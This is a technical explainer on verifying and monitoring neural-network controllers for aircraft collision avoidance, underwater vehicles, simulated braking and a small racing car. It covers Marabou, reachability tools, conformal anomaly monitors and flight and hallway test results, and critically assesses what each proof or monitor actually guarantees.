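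These violations are less serious than they sound, because the headings are so similar that the gap closes at no more than about 7 meters per second, even at the network's top speed of 70. Each is a turn in the wrong direction, with time left to correct it. The check leaves out the more dangerous cases, in which the intruder is heading sharply toward the aircraft and no turn within the next second can keep the distance from shrinking.

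### Why a safe decision does not make a safe encounter

If two aircraft fly straight at each other at 60 meters per second each, they close at 120 meters per second. The network's aircraft turns at 3 degrees per second, so it needs 30 seconds to turn 90 degrees. If it makes that turn and then flies straight, it must start turning about 4.6 kilometers from the intruder to stay 2 kilometers away. At 5 kilometers, the network can decide to keep straight for another second and still leave room to turn. After four such decisions, the distance is 4.52 kilometers and the maneuver no longer works, although the aircraft won't break the 2-kilometer limit until later. A check of only the decisions made at that limit would miss the earlier ones.

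A violation in one decision doesn't prove that the encounter ends badly either, since later decisions may correct it. Liu and colleagues did not calculate whether an aircraft starting from a normal position could reach the states where they found violations.

Engineers can still prove safety by checking single decisions if they find a set of safe states where every turn the network chooses leads to another state in the set. The region beyond 2,000 meters doesn't qualify, because from some states at its edge the aircraft can't avoid leaving it. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main obstacles to verification. The abstract of their talk, *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* (2022), proposes finding the critical states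 where the choice of action determines future safety and checking the network there, which they say can guarantee safety for a large part of the state space.

### Closed-loop proofs for the ACAS networks

Researchers had more success with another family of avoidance networks, which Boeing did not train. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) has a version for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, and one for small ones, ACAS sXu. Both choose maneuvers from large precomputed tables, which neural networks can replace to save memory. Because the networks learn to copy a table, every table entry provides a reference answer for them. Boeing's planner had no such reference answers.

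*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) replaced a prototype ACAS sXu table of about 2 gigabytes with 50 small networks totaling 792 kilobytes. The networks gave the same advisory as the table in 94.4 percent of states. The program's tools portal lists the paper, although the acknowledgments credit the National Science Foundation and the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

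The team used Marabou to check whether 45 of the networks gave the expected advisory throughout regions where all the table entries agree. In a sample of about 1 percent of these regions, the median network was right in 99.66 percent of the volume, and the worst in 67 percent. These checks alone could not show that the aircraft was safe.

They then applied reachability analysis to the closed loop. They divided the space of relative positions and headings into small cells, found every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. The system had to avoid a near midair collision, which they defined as being within 500 feet horizontally when the aircraft reach the same altitude. With 6.86 million cells the result was inconclusive, but with 34.6 million they proved a separation of at least 1,000 feet. The closed loop was therefore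 safe under the assumptions of the proof, even though individual decisions were sometimes wrong.

Those assumptions are strict. Both aircraft hold constant speeds, and the published proof covers one of the 72 speed pairs in the table. The intruder flies perfectly straight, and the network's aircraft turns at exactly the assumed rate. When the team allowed turn rates to vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second, it fell to 475 feet, too little for a proof. If the aircraft were at the same altitude from the start and far apart, the proof still held at 0.5 degrees per second, which allows only a very gentle turn, with a margin of 820 feet.

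The same analysis of the original table guaranteed only 781 feet in the first case, compared with 1,000 feet for the networks. Both figures are lower bounds that depend on how coarse the cells are, so the comparison doesn't show that the networks are safer.

ACAS Xu is a standard benchmark, but researchers usually check its networks outside the control loop, as *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) points out. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* sets out ten closed-loop tests for aircraft at the same altitude, using five of the benchmark's 45 networks and the logic that switches between them. Two verification tools proved that the system was safe in all ten scenarios, despite uncertainty about the starting position. This result is stronger than any check of single decisions, but it covers only those ten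 scenarios.

### The flight test

Boeing demonstrated its planner in 2021 at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake in Washington State, with a Cessna 208 Grand Caravan as the test aircraft. A second aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position by radio. Collins supplied run-time assurance, as it had for taxiing, but here the fallback was to switch to another plan instead of stopping the aircraft.

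*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how the parts work together. When an alert reports nearby traffic, the neural network and a backup planner each propose a route. Collins's software predicts where the intruder will go and where the aircraft would go under each plan. It then checks the separation between them and selects a plan for the aircraft to fly. This selection can keep the aircraft safe only if at least one of the two plans is safe.

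Cofer's slides list four kinds of demonstration: ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving patch of bad weather, a deliberately defective network, and replanning to check further ahead. They don't indicate which the team flew and which it only simulated.

Cofer and colleagues wrote a 2022 conference paper about the flights, *Flight test of a collision avoidance neural network with run-time assurance*. Neither his later slides nor Boeing's paper gives the number of encounters, how often the software rejected the network's plan, or what went wrong in the air. The number matters because a network that fails in 2 percent of encounters would still have a 67 percent chance of getting through 20 without a failure.

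It is also unclear whether the network that flew is the one Marabou analyzed. Liu and colleagues say their network had been flight-tested with two light aircraft, and that they still found conditions that trigger unexpected and potentially unsafe actions. But their network has two layers of 64 units and controls only direction, while Boeing's paper describes a network with two layers of 256 units.

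The abstract of a 2022 talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, claims that run-time assurance in a recent flight demonstration served to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behavior. In 2020, Cofer had stated the Phase 2 goal more carefully, as keeping the required separation "given assumptions about traffic behavior". Such a guarantee depends on predicting the intruder's path. At 60 meters per second, an intruder travels 24 kilometers during a 400-second plan. If it turns 5 degrees at the start, it ends up about 2.1 kilometers from where a straight-line prediction would put it, which is more than the separation the planner is supposed to keep. The software therefore has to keep checking the intruder's position and replan early enough for a new maneuver to work.

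## Vanderbilt's toolchain and the underwater vehicle

In Phase 1, Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle had to follow and inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map. Vanderbilt University contributed its ALC toolchain and a statistical monitor. The toolchain stores a project's system model, training data, networks and safety argument together, so a reviewer can trace how each depends on the others. The monitor raises an alarm when a network's input stops resembling the training data.

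### The inspection task

Water blocks GPS and most radio signals, so an underwater vehicle has to estimate its own position, and nobody ashore can quickly take over. According to DARPA, a vehicle would previously have needed detailed, multi-step instructions and several missions for this kind of inspection. With learned components, the vehicle completed the job safely in one mission from basic guidance, and people had less data to analyze.

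DARPA also reports that the mission took significantly less time and energy, but it gives no figures for either and doesn't describe the mission used for comparison. It doesn't report how many times the team ran the test, how closely the vehicle followed the structure, or whether a monitor ever had to intervene. The demonstration is evidence that the software worked on Northrop Grumman's platform, but it doesn't show how reliably, and Vanderbilt published numbers only for simulations.

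### The BlueROV2 simulation

The BlueROV2 is a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters, which an operator normally steers through a cable. Vanderbilt wrote software that makes a simulated BlueROV2 autonomous. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software works. One neural network labels images from a sonar that scans the seafloor on either side of the vehicle, and another filters noise from the sonar that detects obstacles ahead. Planning software turns the results into a heading, a speed and a depth.

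A *behavior tree* determines whether the vehicle continues its mission or takes an emergency action. It is a hierarchy of tasks and checks that programmers first used in computer games. A low battery has the highest priority and makes the vehicle surface. If the vehicle hasn't detected the pipe for 120 seconds, it circles until it finds the pipe. The limit is long because sections of pipe may be buried, but at half a meter per second the vehicle would travel 60 meters before reacting.

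Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* says the software is also prepared to run on the real vehicle. Vanderbilt put the toolchain and the BlueROV2 example on GitHub in March 2023 as AbLECPS (2023), but AbLECPS's *UUV Activity definitions* says the code for the real vehicle was "not part of the release yet".

### One network's path through the toolchain

*Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) follows one network from design to safety case. The network steered a different simulated vehicle, the torpedo-shaped ECA A9, along a pipeline. It output a heading for each image from a forward-looking camera, and a conventional controller turned the heading into commands for four fins and a propeller.

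The engineers started with a system model, a diagram of the components and the messages between them. A reviewer can use it to see what the network receives and what its output can affect. In this vehicle, the controller held a fixed depth and discarded the vertical part of the network's heading, so a bad output could turn the vehicle the wrong way but could not command a dive.

The team used a conventional planner to generate the training data. The simulator gave the planner the pipe's true position, so its headings could serve as the correct answers for training. The team ran the planner twice on each of many pipe layouts, once normally and once with random noise added to the vehicle's path. Without the noise, the data would have included few views of the pipe from off course, where the network most needs to steer correctly. The stored settings also let a reviewer check the range of the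 data. All of it came from clear water over a flat seabed, with a pipe of constant size and color, so it would not support a claim that the vehicle can follow a rusty pipe in murky water.

During training, the team tried several network designs before choosing a modified version of DAVE-2, which Nvidia had developed for steering cars. Using the same tests to choose the best of several designs and to measure its performance tends to overstate that performance. A record of every attempt lets a reviewer see how many there were.

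The toolchain can also build the monitor at this stage. *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, by the project's leader, Karsai, describes running the trained network in the simulator and constructing a monitor from the results. The toolchain links each monitor to its data and its network, so a reviewer can confirm that the monitor belongs to the installed version of the network and not an earlier one.

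The team tested the network on the complete simulated vehicle, measuring the heading error, the distance from the pipe, and whether the pipe stayed in the camera's view. A reviewer can treat the last two as closed-loop evidence. Hartsell and colleagues plot the distance over time but report no average path-following error.

The last step links the results to an assurance case of about 100 blocks, whose main claim is that the vehicle never hits the pipeline. In a simplified version, this claim depends on the claims that the network's headings are safe and that the team has found and dealt with possible dangerous behavior. A reviewer who doubts the statistical evidence for the headings can follow a link from the argument to the test data and the component. The toolchain could also store proofs about the network, but Hartsell and colleagues say that the available method, estimating the set of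 possible outputs, is usually not enough to assure a complete system.

Later versions added more kinds of evidence. Assured Autonomy's *ALC Toolchain* lists reachability analysis during operation and ReSonAte, which recalculates risk during a mission.

### Tracing a network back to its data

*Data provenance* is the record of where data came from and what engineers made from it. For each run, the ALC toolchain records the settings, the network versions, and the data used for training, validation and evaluation. It also records any earlier network whose weights served as the starting point and any network that steered the vehicle while the simulator produced new data, so one network's history can include several others.

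If engineers discover that one batch of simulations stored the wrong pipe position, they can follow the links forward to every network trained on that batch, then to the monitors and safety claims that depend on those networks. After an accident, investigators can follow the links back from the installed network to its training images.

The toolchain keeps large files on a server and a short description of each in a database with version control. Each change to the model gets a *hash*, an identifier calculated from its contents, and the toolchain can restore any earlier version. It stores configuration files with the results so that engineers can repeat a run. Training usually involves random choices, so retraining may still produce slightly different weights. The saved weights are therefore better evidence than the ability to retrain.

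People can break such a record by copying the wrong file from one step to the next. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team automated the whole sequence to prevent such mistakes. An engineer draws the jobs and their dependencies, and the software passes results between jobs, repeats steps until they meet a target, and resumes after an error without rerunning finished jobs. The paper's examples train two networks for pipe following, one that labels sonar images and one that learns to steer by trial and error.

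A complete record shows where the evidence came from, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Pierre Radulescu-Banu's review of *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components* (2019), a case study of the pipe follower, mentions that the team was adding Scenic, the language Berkeley used for its taxiing tests. Scenic could widen the range of training scenes, but only to those the simulator can render.

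### How the monitor scores an image

Vanderbilt's monitor uses *conformal anomaly detection*, which compares each new input with examples that engineers set aside in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) adapted the method to camera images in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*.

The engineers divide their data into a training set and a *calibration set*. They use the training set to build a function that gives any image a *nonconformity score*, which is higher the stranger the image. Cai and Koutsoukos tried two such functions:

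- A *variational autoencoder* compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, which is usually larger for unfamiliar images.
- *Deep support vector data description*, or SVDD, uses a network trained to map familiar images close to one central point. The score is the squared distance from that point.

The monitor then scores every calibration image and stores the results. During operation, it gives each new image a *p-value*:

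p = (calibration images that score at least as high) / (all calibration images).

If 20 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is about 0.01. For images drawn in the same way as the calibration set, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1 percent of them fall below 0.01. A camera that takes 20 images a second would produce a p-value that low every 5 seconds on average, even if nothing had changed, so an alarm based on single images would go off too often to be useful.

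### Accumulating small p-values

To combine the evidence from several p-values, the monitor uses a *martingale*, which behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. The *power martingale* starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

ε × p^(ε − 1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the total from 1 to 125, and three of 0.5 then reduce it to 44. Ten in a row at 0.01 give about 9.8 million, while ten at 0.5 give 0.03.

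The game is fair because the factor averages 1 when p-values are spread evenly. If the p-values are also independent, the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. A large total is therefore strong evidence that the images no longer come from the same source. Cai and Koutsoukos average the martingale over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so users don't have to choose one.

The SVDD version multiplies the factors only for the last 5 to 20 images. Without such a window, the monitor would react slowly after a long quiet period. For example, after 100 p-values of 0.5, the power martingale with ε = 0.5 would need 22 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to return to 1.

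The autoencoder version instead generates 5 to 20 slightly different reconstructions of the current image and calculates a martingale from their p-values. At each step, it adds the martingale's logarithm to a running total and subtracts a fixed amount. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

### Rain in a driving simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a learned controller applied the brakes. They trained the network and the monitors on 8,160 images with rain set between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 100, and used another 2,040 for calibration.

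The rain changed the image but not the car's grip, so it could cause harm only through the network's errors. The network's average error in testing was 0.56 meters. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 meters, and the car hit the car in front.

The team simulated 200 runs. The rain exceeded 20 in 92 of them and stayed within the training range in the other 108. Cai and Koutsoukos published results for each version in the table with two sets of alarm parameters. The table shows results from the set with fewer false alarms, or from the faster set where the two tied. The other sets gave at most two false alarms. The monitors missed none of the 92 runs with rain above 20.

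| Monitor | False alarms in 108 runs | Average delay after rain passed 20 | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 0 | 0.99 s | 18.7 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 0 | 0.93 s | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 0 | 0.92 s | 75.2 ms |
| SVDD, last 5 images | 1 | 1.04 s | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD, last 10 images | 0 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD, last 20 images | 0 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |

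The distance network took 3.9 milliseconds per image, so the SVDD monitor adds little to the computing load. With 20 reconstructions, the autoencoder took longer than the 50 milliseconds between images, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the running times as much shorter than that interval. They measured all these times on a desktop computer with a graphics processor.

At 95 km/h, which is within the range of starting speeds, a car travels more than 17 meters in 0.66 seconds. The team stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the tests don't show whether a backup could still have prevented a crash.

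The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. A typical run lasted about 7 seconds, so the 108 runs total less than 13 minutes of driving. A true rate of about one false alarm every four minutes could still produce none in that time. The team also chose its thresholds by searching for values that kept the average delay below 25 images. If it searched over these same runs, results on new runs might be worse.

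Koutsoukos reports a harder test in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Using Boeing's airport images, the team trained a monitor on airplanes and ground vehicles, then tested it on images of people, a class absent from its training. Given a random image from a known class and one from the unknown class, the monitor ranked the unknown one as stranger about 85 percent of the time. This is far from perfect detection, though the monitor was given individual frames and could not combine evidence over time.

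### Lost pipes and failing thrusters

Karsai and Koutsoukos both show the monitor's output when the underwater vehicle, a BlueROV2, loses sight of the pipeline, but neither reports a detection delay or a false-alarm rate. The vehicle is planned to slow to its minimum speed as the monitor's output rises. If the output keeps rising, the software would stop using the network's estimate of the pipe's position until the sonar images look familiar again.

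Stojcsics and colleagues published quantitative results for thruster failures, on missions that followed waypoints instead of a pipe. A neural network received 13 inputs, which were the command sent to each thruster, each thruster's measured speed, and the commanded change of heading. It estimated which thruster had failed and how badly. The software then reduced the opposite thruster's output to match if the fault was mild, and switched off both thrusters if it was severe.

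The team simulated 20 faults three times each. Without the fault software, the vehicle failed to complete 27 of 60 missions and strayed 5.75 meters from its path on average. With it, the vehicle failed to complete 6, all with a severely damaged rear thruster. The published average error with the software is 1.63 meters, about the same as for an undamaged vehicle, but this average leaves out the two faults the vehicle couldn't overcome. With those included, it is 1.99 meters, still about a third of the error without the software. The software adjusted the thrusters 2.42 seconds after the fault on average, but took 8.37 seconds for one mild fault.

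The conformal monitor had a different job here. It calculated a p-value for every possible diagnosis, then two measures of trust. *Credibility* is the p-value of the network's own diagnosis, and *confidence* is 1 minus the highest p-value among the alternatives. The team accepted a diagnosis when

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1.

The minus sign is odd because it makes the software more likely to accept a diagnosis when another is also plausible. The team found these weights by an automated search on eight test sequences, and a reviewer would want to see whether they work as well on others.

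Stojcsics and colleagues say that the monitor raised the network's recall from 84.05 to 98.37 percent. Recall normally means the share of real cases that a system detects, but the published percentages are consistent with each other if 98.37 percent is the share of the network's correct diagnoses that the monitor accepted. In that case, the monitor rejected about 70 percent of the wrong diagnoses and fewer than 2 percent of the correct ones, and about 94.5 percent of the diagnoses it accepted were right, compared with 84 percent without the monitor.

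When a diagnosis is rejected, the software treats the vehicle as healthy. This avoids switching off a working thruster, but the vehicle could also carry on as before after a fault unlike anything in the training data. Repeated rejections should probably trigger a separate fallback.

Vanderbilt also developed a monitor that limits the error rate of classifiers more directly. In *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) claim a small, bounded error rate with few inputs left undecided. They demonstrate the method on a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and traffic signs.

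### An alarm does not mean danger

The monitor checks whether an input is unusual, not whether the network's answer is wrong. In one normal run of the braking test, p-values fell as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, but the total stayed too low to trigger an alarm. The sign had nothing to do with the distance to the car ahead.

The gap is clearer in another experiment, in which Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 105 attacks that used black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitor detected all 105, but the car crashed in only 69. If the car had stopped at every alarm, 36 of the stops would not have been needed to prevent a crash.

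Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that unusual inputs don't necessarily cause large errors, and leave identifying which ones do to future work. Koutsoukos later proposed a partial solution using a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. The monitor multiplies the reconstruction error by this map, so a strange road sign adds little to the result if it barely affects the output. But the map comes from the same network, so if the network misses a real obstacle, the monitor may miss it too.

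A network can also fail on images similar to those it was trained on. Berkeley's retrained taxiing networks still steered the aircraft off course at the runway intersection, although their training images included it. A conformal monitor built from those images would be unlikely to raise an alarm there.

### Why consecutive images weaken the guarantee

The statistical guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the examples are equally likely in any order. Images collected independently from many runs satisfy this, but consecutive video frames don't, because each looks much like the one before.

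If an ordinary scene is among the strangest 1 percent of the training conditions, its first frame gets a p-value of 0.01, and so do the next nine, because they show almost the same scene. The power martingale with ε = 0.5 then reaches 9.8 million, as if ten separate rare events had occurred instead of one.

Cai and Koutsoukos recognized this problem. For the SVDD version, they reply that a camera can take images much faster than the scene changes, so the frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise and their order hardly matters. That makes the frames exchangeable with one another, but the guarantee also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images. Ten copies of one picture, for example, would meet the first condition without being ten new samples. Cai and Koutsoukos concede that the p-values in a window may not be independent or evenly spread.

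One of their results suggests that the difference matters. With a window of 20 images and the lower of two thresholds, the monitor raised one false alarm in the 108 normal runs. That threshold was 16 on a logarithmic scale, or about 9 million if the logarithm is natural. The runs contained roughly 15,000 windows, so under the guarantee the chance of any false alarm would have been below 0.2 percent.

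To address this in the autoencoder version, Cai and Koutsoukos draw all the reconstructions from the current image, so the martingale doesn't combine p-values from different frames. They treat the resulting p-values as independent. But if the image itself is hard to reconstruct, all the reconstructions will probably score badly together, and one unusual scene can again look like many.

In practice, the low false-alarm rates come from thresholds tuned on simulated runs, not from the theorem. Engineers could recover a guarantee by calibrating on whole runs instead of single images. They would record the highest martingale value in each of 99 independent normal runs and trigger the alarm only when a new run exceeds the largest of these values. A new normal run under the same conditions would then have at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. This calibration would be easy in a simulator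 but much harder at sea, where each run is a full mission.

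## Proving a neural controller safe in the closed loop

Marabou's checks of Boeing's avoidance network covered single decisions, but a series of acceptable decisions can still end in a collision. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt University built tools that follow the closed loop through many decisions in a row and prove that the vehicle avoids every unsafe state. The proofs hold for a mathematical model of the vehicle and its sensors. When the Pennsylvania team tested its networks on a miniature racing car in an ordinary hallway, two that had been proved safe in the model crashed in 18 of 20 runs because the car's sensor produced faults that the model left out.

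### One step at a time

In reachability analysis of a closed loop, the software starts with a set of states the vehicle might be in. It works out limits on the commands the network could give anywhere in that set, moves the vehicle model forward under all those commands to get the next set, and repeats the calculation from there. If no set includes an unsafe state before the end of the chosen period, or *time horizon*, the vehicle is safe for that long from every starting state.

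The calculated sets usually also contain some states that the vehicle can't reach. This *over-approximation* never causes the proof to miss an unsafe state that the vehicle can reach, but it can make the proof fail for a safe vehicle.

A very small network is enough to show the problem. Suppose a vehicle is x meters to the right of a line, with x between 1 and 2, and must never stray more than 1 meter to the left. Its network is a single ReLU unit, so a positive x passes through unchanged. The output is the vehicle's speed toward the line in meters per second, and the network updates it every half second:

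new x = x − 0.5 × ReLU(x).

Each step halves a positive x, so the vehicle approaches the line and never crosses it. But suppose the software records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. If x is between 1 and 2, so is the speed. The software then calculates the lowest new position from the lowest x and the highest speed, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. It calculates the highest from the highest x and the lowest speed, which gives 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

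| Step | True range of x | Calculated range of speed | Calculated range of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 2 | – | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

After three steps, the true range has shrunk to an eighth of its width, but the calculated range has tripled and extends 1.5 meters to the left of the line, so the proof fails. The error arises because the calculation combines a vehicle at 1 meter with the speed for a vehicle at 2 meters, which never happens.

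One remedy is to split the starting set. For the half from 1 to 1.5 meters, the first step gives a range of 0.25 to 1 meter, and for the half from 1.5 to 2 meters, it gives 0.5 to 1.25 meters. Together the two results span 1 meter, compared with 1.5 meters without the split. Smaller pieces give tighter results, but the software has to repeat the whole analysis for each piece.

### Linking the position to the command

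Vanderbilt's NNV avoids the impossible pairings with *star sets*, which *NNV* (2020) describes. A star set expresses every quantity through the same few variables and puts linear constraints on those variables. In the example, x = 1.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1. The speed is also 1.5 + 0.5a, so the new position is

1.5 + 0.5a − 0.5 × (1.5 + 0.5a) = 0.75 + 0.25a,

which runs from 0.5 to 1, the exact answer. Position and speed share the variable a, so a vehicle at 1 meter always gets its own speed.

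NNV pushes such a set through the network one layer at a time. Weighted sums change only the set's coefficients. Like Marabou, NNV's exact method splits the problem at ReLU units whose input can be either positive or negative. A faster method avoids the splits by covering both cases with one slightly larger set. If the exact method finds a violation, NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that cause it, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). This complete set is more useful for repairing a network than a single counterexample.

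For vehicles with linear equations of motion, star sets can eliminate the runaway growth seen in an earlier method. A turning car's equations are nonlinear because its motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, so the analysis must approximate the vehicle's set even when the network's set is exact.

### Verisig turns a network into differential equations

Engineers already had tools for tracking sets of possible states through a *hybrid system*, a model that changes smoothly under differential equations and occasionally switches from one group of equations to another. Most vehicle models have this form, but neural networks don't. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), a paper funded under the DARPA program, showed how to rewrite a network as a hybrid system so that an existing tool can analyze the network and the vehicle together.

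The method works for networks built from the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its slope depends only on its own value:

σ′ = σ(1 − σ).

For a neuron whose weighted sum is z, Verisig introduces an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1, and defines g(t) = σ(tz). At the start g is 0.5, whatever z is. It then changes at the rate

dg/dt = z × g × (1 − g),

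and at t = 1 it equals σ(z), the neuron's output. If z is 2, for example, g starts at 0.5, rises at first by 0.5 per unit of time, and reaches 0.88 at t = 1. If the software knows only a range for z, it follows all the corresponding curves and gets a range for the output.

All the neurons in a layer go through this process at the same time. The model then switches to the next layer, computes new weighted sums from the outputs, sets every g back to 0.5 and restarts the artificial clock. After the last layer, the model passes the command to the vehicle's equations.

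The Pennsylvania team passed the combined system to Flow*, which represents each set by polynomials plus an error margin. The polynomials link position and command much as a star set does. With small changes, the method also handles the hyperbolic tangent, another smooth function, but it doesn't apply to ReLU networks such as Boeing's.

Ivanov and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, an algorithm can in principle always determine what a sigmoid network with one hidden layer can output. For deeper networks, their proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. Flow* gives no such guarantee for either kind of network and may finish without an answer.

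Their first test was a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gather speed for another. A controller usually passes if it averages at least 90 over 100 random trials. For a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the team divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved a score of at least 90 from every position in 12 of them. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed for the last interval, and a simulation from its edge scored 88, which showed that the network can score below 90 from there.

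The second test used a simulated quadrotor steered by a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The team proved that from any start within a 10-centimeter square, the quadrotor stays within 0.32 meters of its planned path for 30 control steps. They split the square into 16 pieces, which together took about 7.5 hours to analyze.

### The racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) set a much harder problem, in which the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, had to drive through hallways with right-angle turns using only lidar. A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction. The network received some of these distances and set the steering angle ten times a second, while the throttle stayed constant and the car reached about 2.4 meters per second.

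The goal was to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimeter range in the middle of the hallway, never comes within 0.3 meters of a wall during the first 7 seconds. In that time, the car gets through the first turn and the controller makes 70 steering decisions.

The team trained networks with two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 neurons, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms called DDPG and TD3. It then ran Verisig on them:

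- With 21 rays, Verisig proved 7 of 12 networks safe. It ran out of time on four, and the software crashed on one.
- With 41 rays, it completed 98 of 100 pieces of the starting range for the smaller network, but the other two were still running after 24 hours. It ran out of time on the larger network.
- With 61 rays, it finished neither network.

For the 21-ray networks, pieces took an average of 1 to 2.4 hours each, depending on the network. The 98 finished pieces of the 41-ray network averaged 3.3 hours, which adds up to about two weeks of processor time for 7 seconds of driving. The team ran pieces in parallel on an 80-core machine to save time.

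The network accounted for only about 10 percent of this time. Most of the rest went into analyzing the car and, above all, the lidar. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately. When a ray is almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in the car's heading also produces a large uncertainty in the distance. For a wall 1 meter away, turning the car by 1 degree can change the reading by 27 centimeters if the ray points 75 degrees from the perpendicular, but by less than a millimeter if it points straight at the wall.

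### What the proofs missed in the hallway

The team then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each of the twelve 21-ray networks made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unaltered. The counts below are sums of the published results for individual networks.

| Training algorithm | Verisig's result | Networks | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
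|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Proved safe | 2 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| DDPG | No proof | 4 | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Proved safe | 5 | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| TD3 | No proof | 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These crashes are consistent with the proofs, which all assumed that a ray measures the distance to the wall it points at. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor reports that nothing is there, and the network may steer toward the apparent opening. Some rays failed even when most of these surfaces were covered.

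In the covered hallway, networks with a proof crashed in 9 percent of runs and those without one in 10 percent. These counts don't show that networks with a proof were safer, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the verification result correlates strongly with safe behavior there. The counts support only the weaker claim that the model describes the hallway fairly well when the lidar works. In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more than the proof. DDPG networks crashed in 38 of 60 runs and TD3 networks in 6 of 60.

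The effort needed for a proof was a somewhat better guide. Verisig had to cut the starting range into 0.2-centimeter pieces for the two DDPG networks it proved safe, but 0.5-centimeter pieces were enough for all five TD3 networks. The team interprets the need for small pieces as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input, and the two DDPG networks did react that way when rays went missing. Proof effort still isn't a reliable guide, because two networks that Verisig could not prove safe were safe in 8 of 10 uncovered runs.

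Removing five rays near the corner reproduced the crashes in simulation. With those rays missing, one of the DDPG networks that had been proved safe was safe in only 24 percent of simulated runs, while a TD3 network that had also been proved safe was safe in 83 percent. The team tried and failed to train a network that tolerates such faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treated the reflections as adversarial noise because they look like gaps in the surroundings.

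### A monitor for each assumption

The racing car had no software to detect that the proof's assumption about the lidar had failed. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues add such software in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). They write down a proof's assumptions, build a monitor for each, and combine the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the probability that the proof applies.

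They tried this on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, based on one of the program's challenge problems. To keep the pipe within range of its side-looking sonar, the vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 meters away for the next 30 seconds. A network steers the vehicle every 2 seconds based on its distance from the pipe and its heading relative to the pipe, so the proof covers about 15 decisions.

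The team's method divides the possible starting states and model settings into small blocks and tries to prove each block safe. For the underwater vehicle, the proof depends on two assumptions:

- The vehicle's distance and heading lie in the region where the proof succeeded. The monitor for this keeps many guesses about the vehicle's state, weighted by how well they fit the measurements, and outputs the share of the weight inside the region.
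- The vehicle moves, and its sensors measure, as the model predicts. The monitor for this tests whether the last four observations fit the model, including a limited error in the measured heading during turns.

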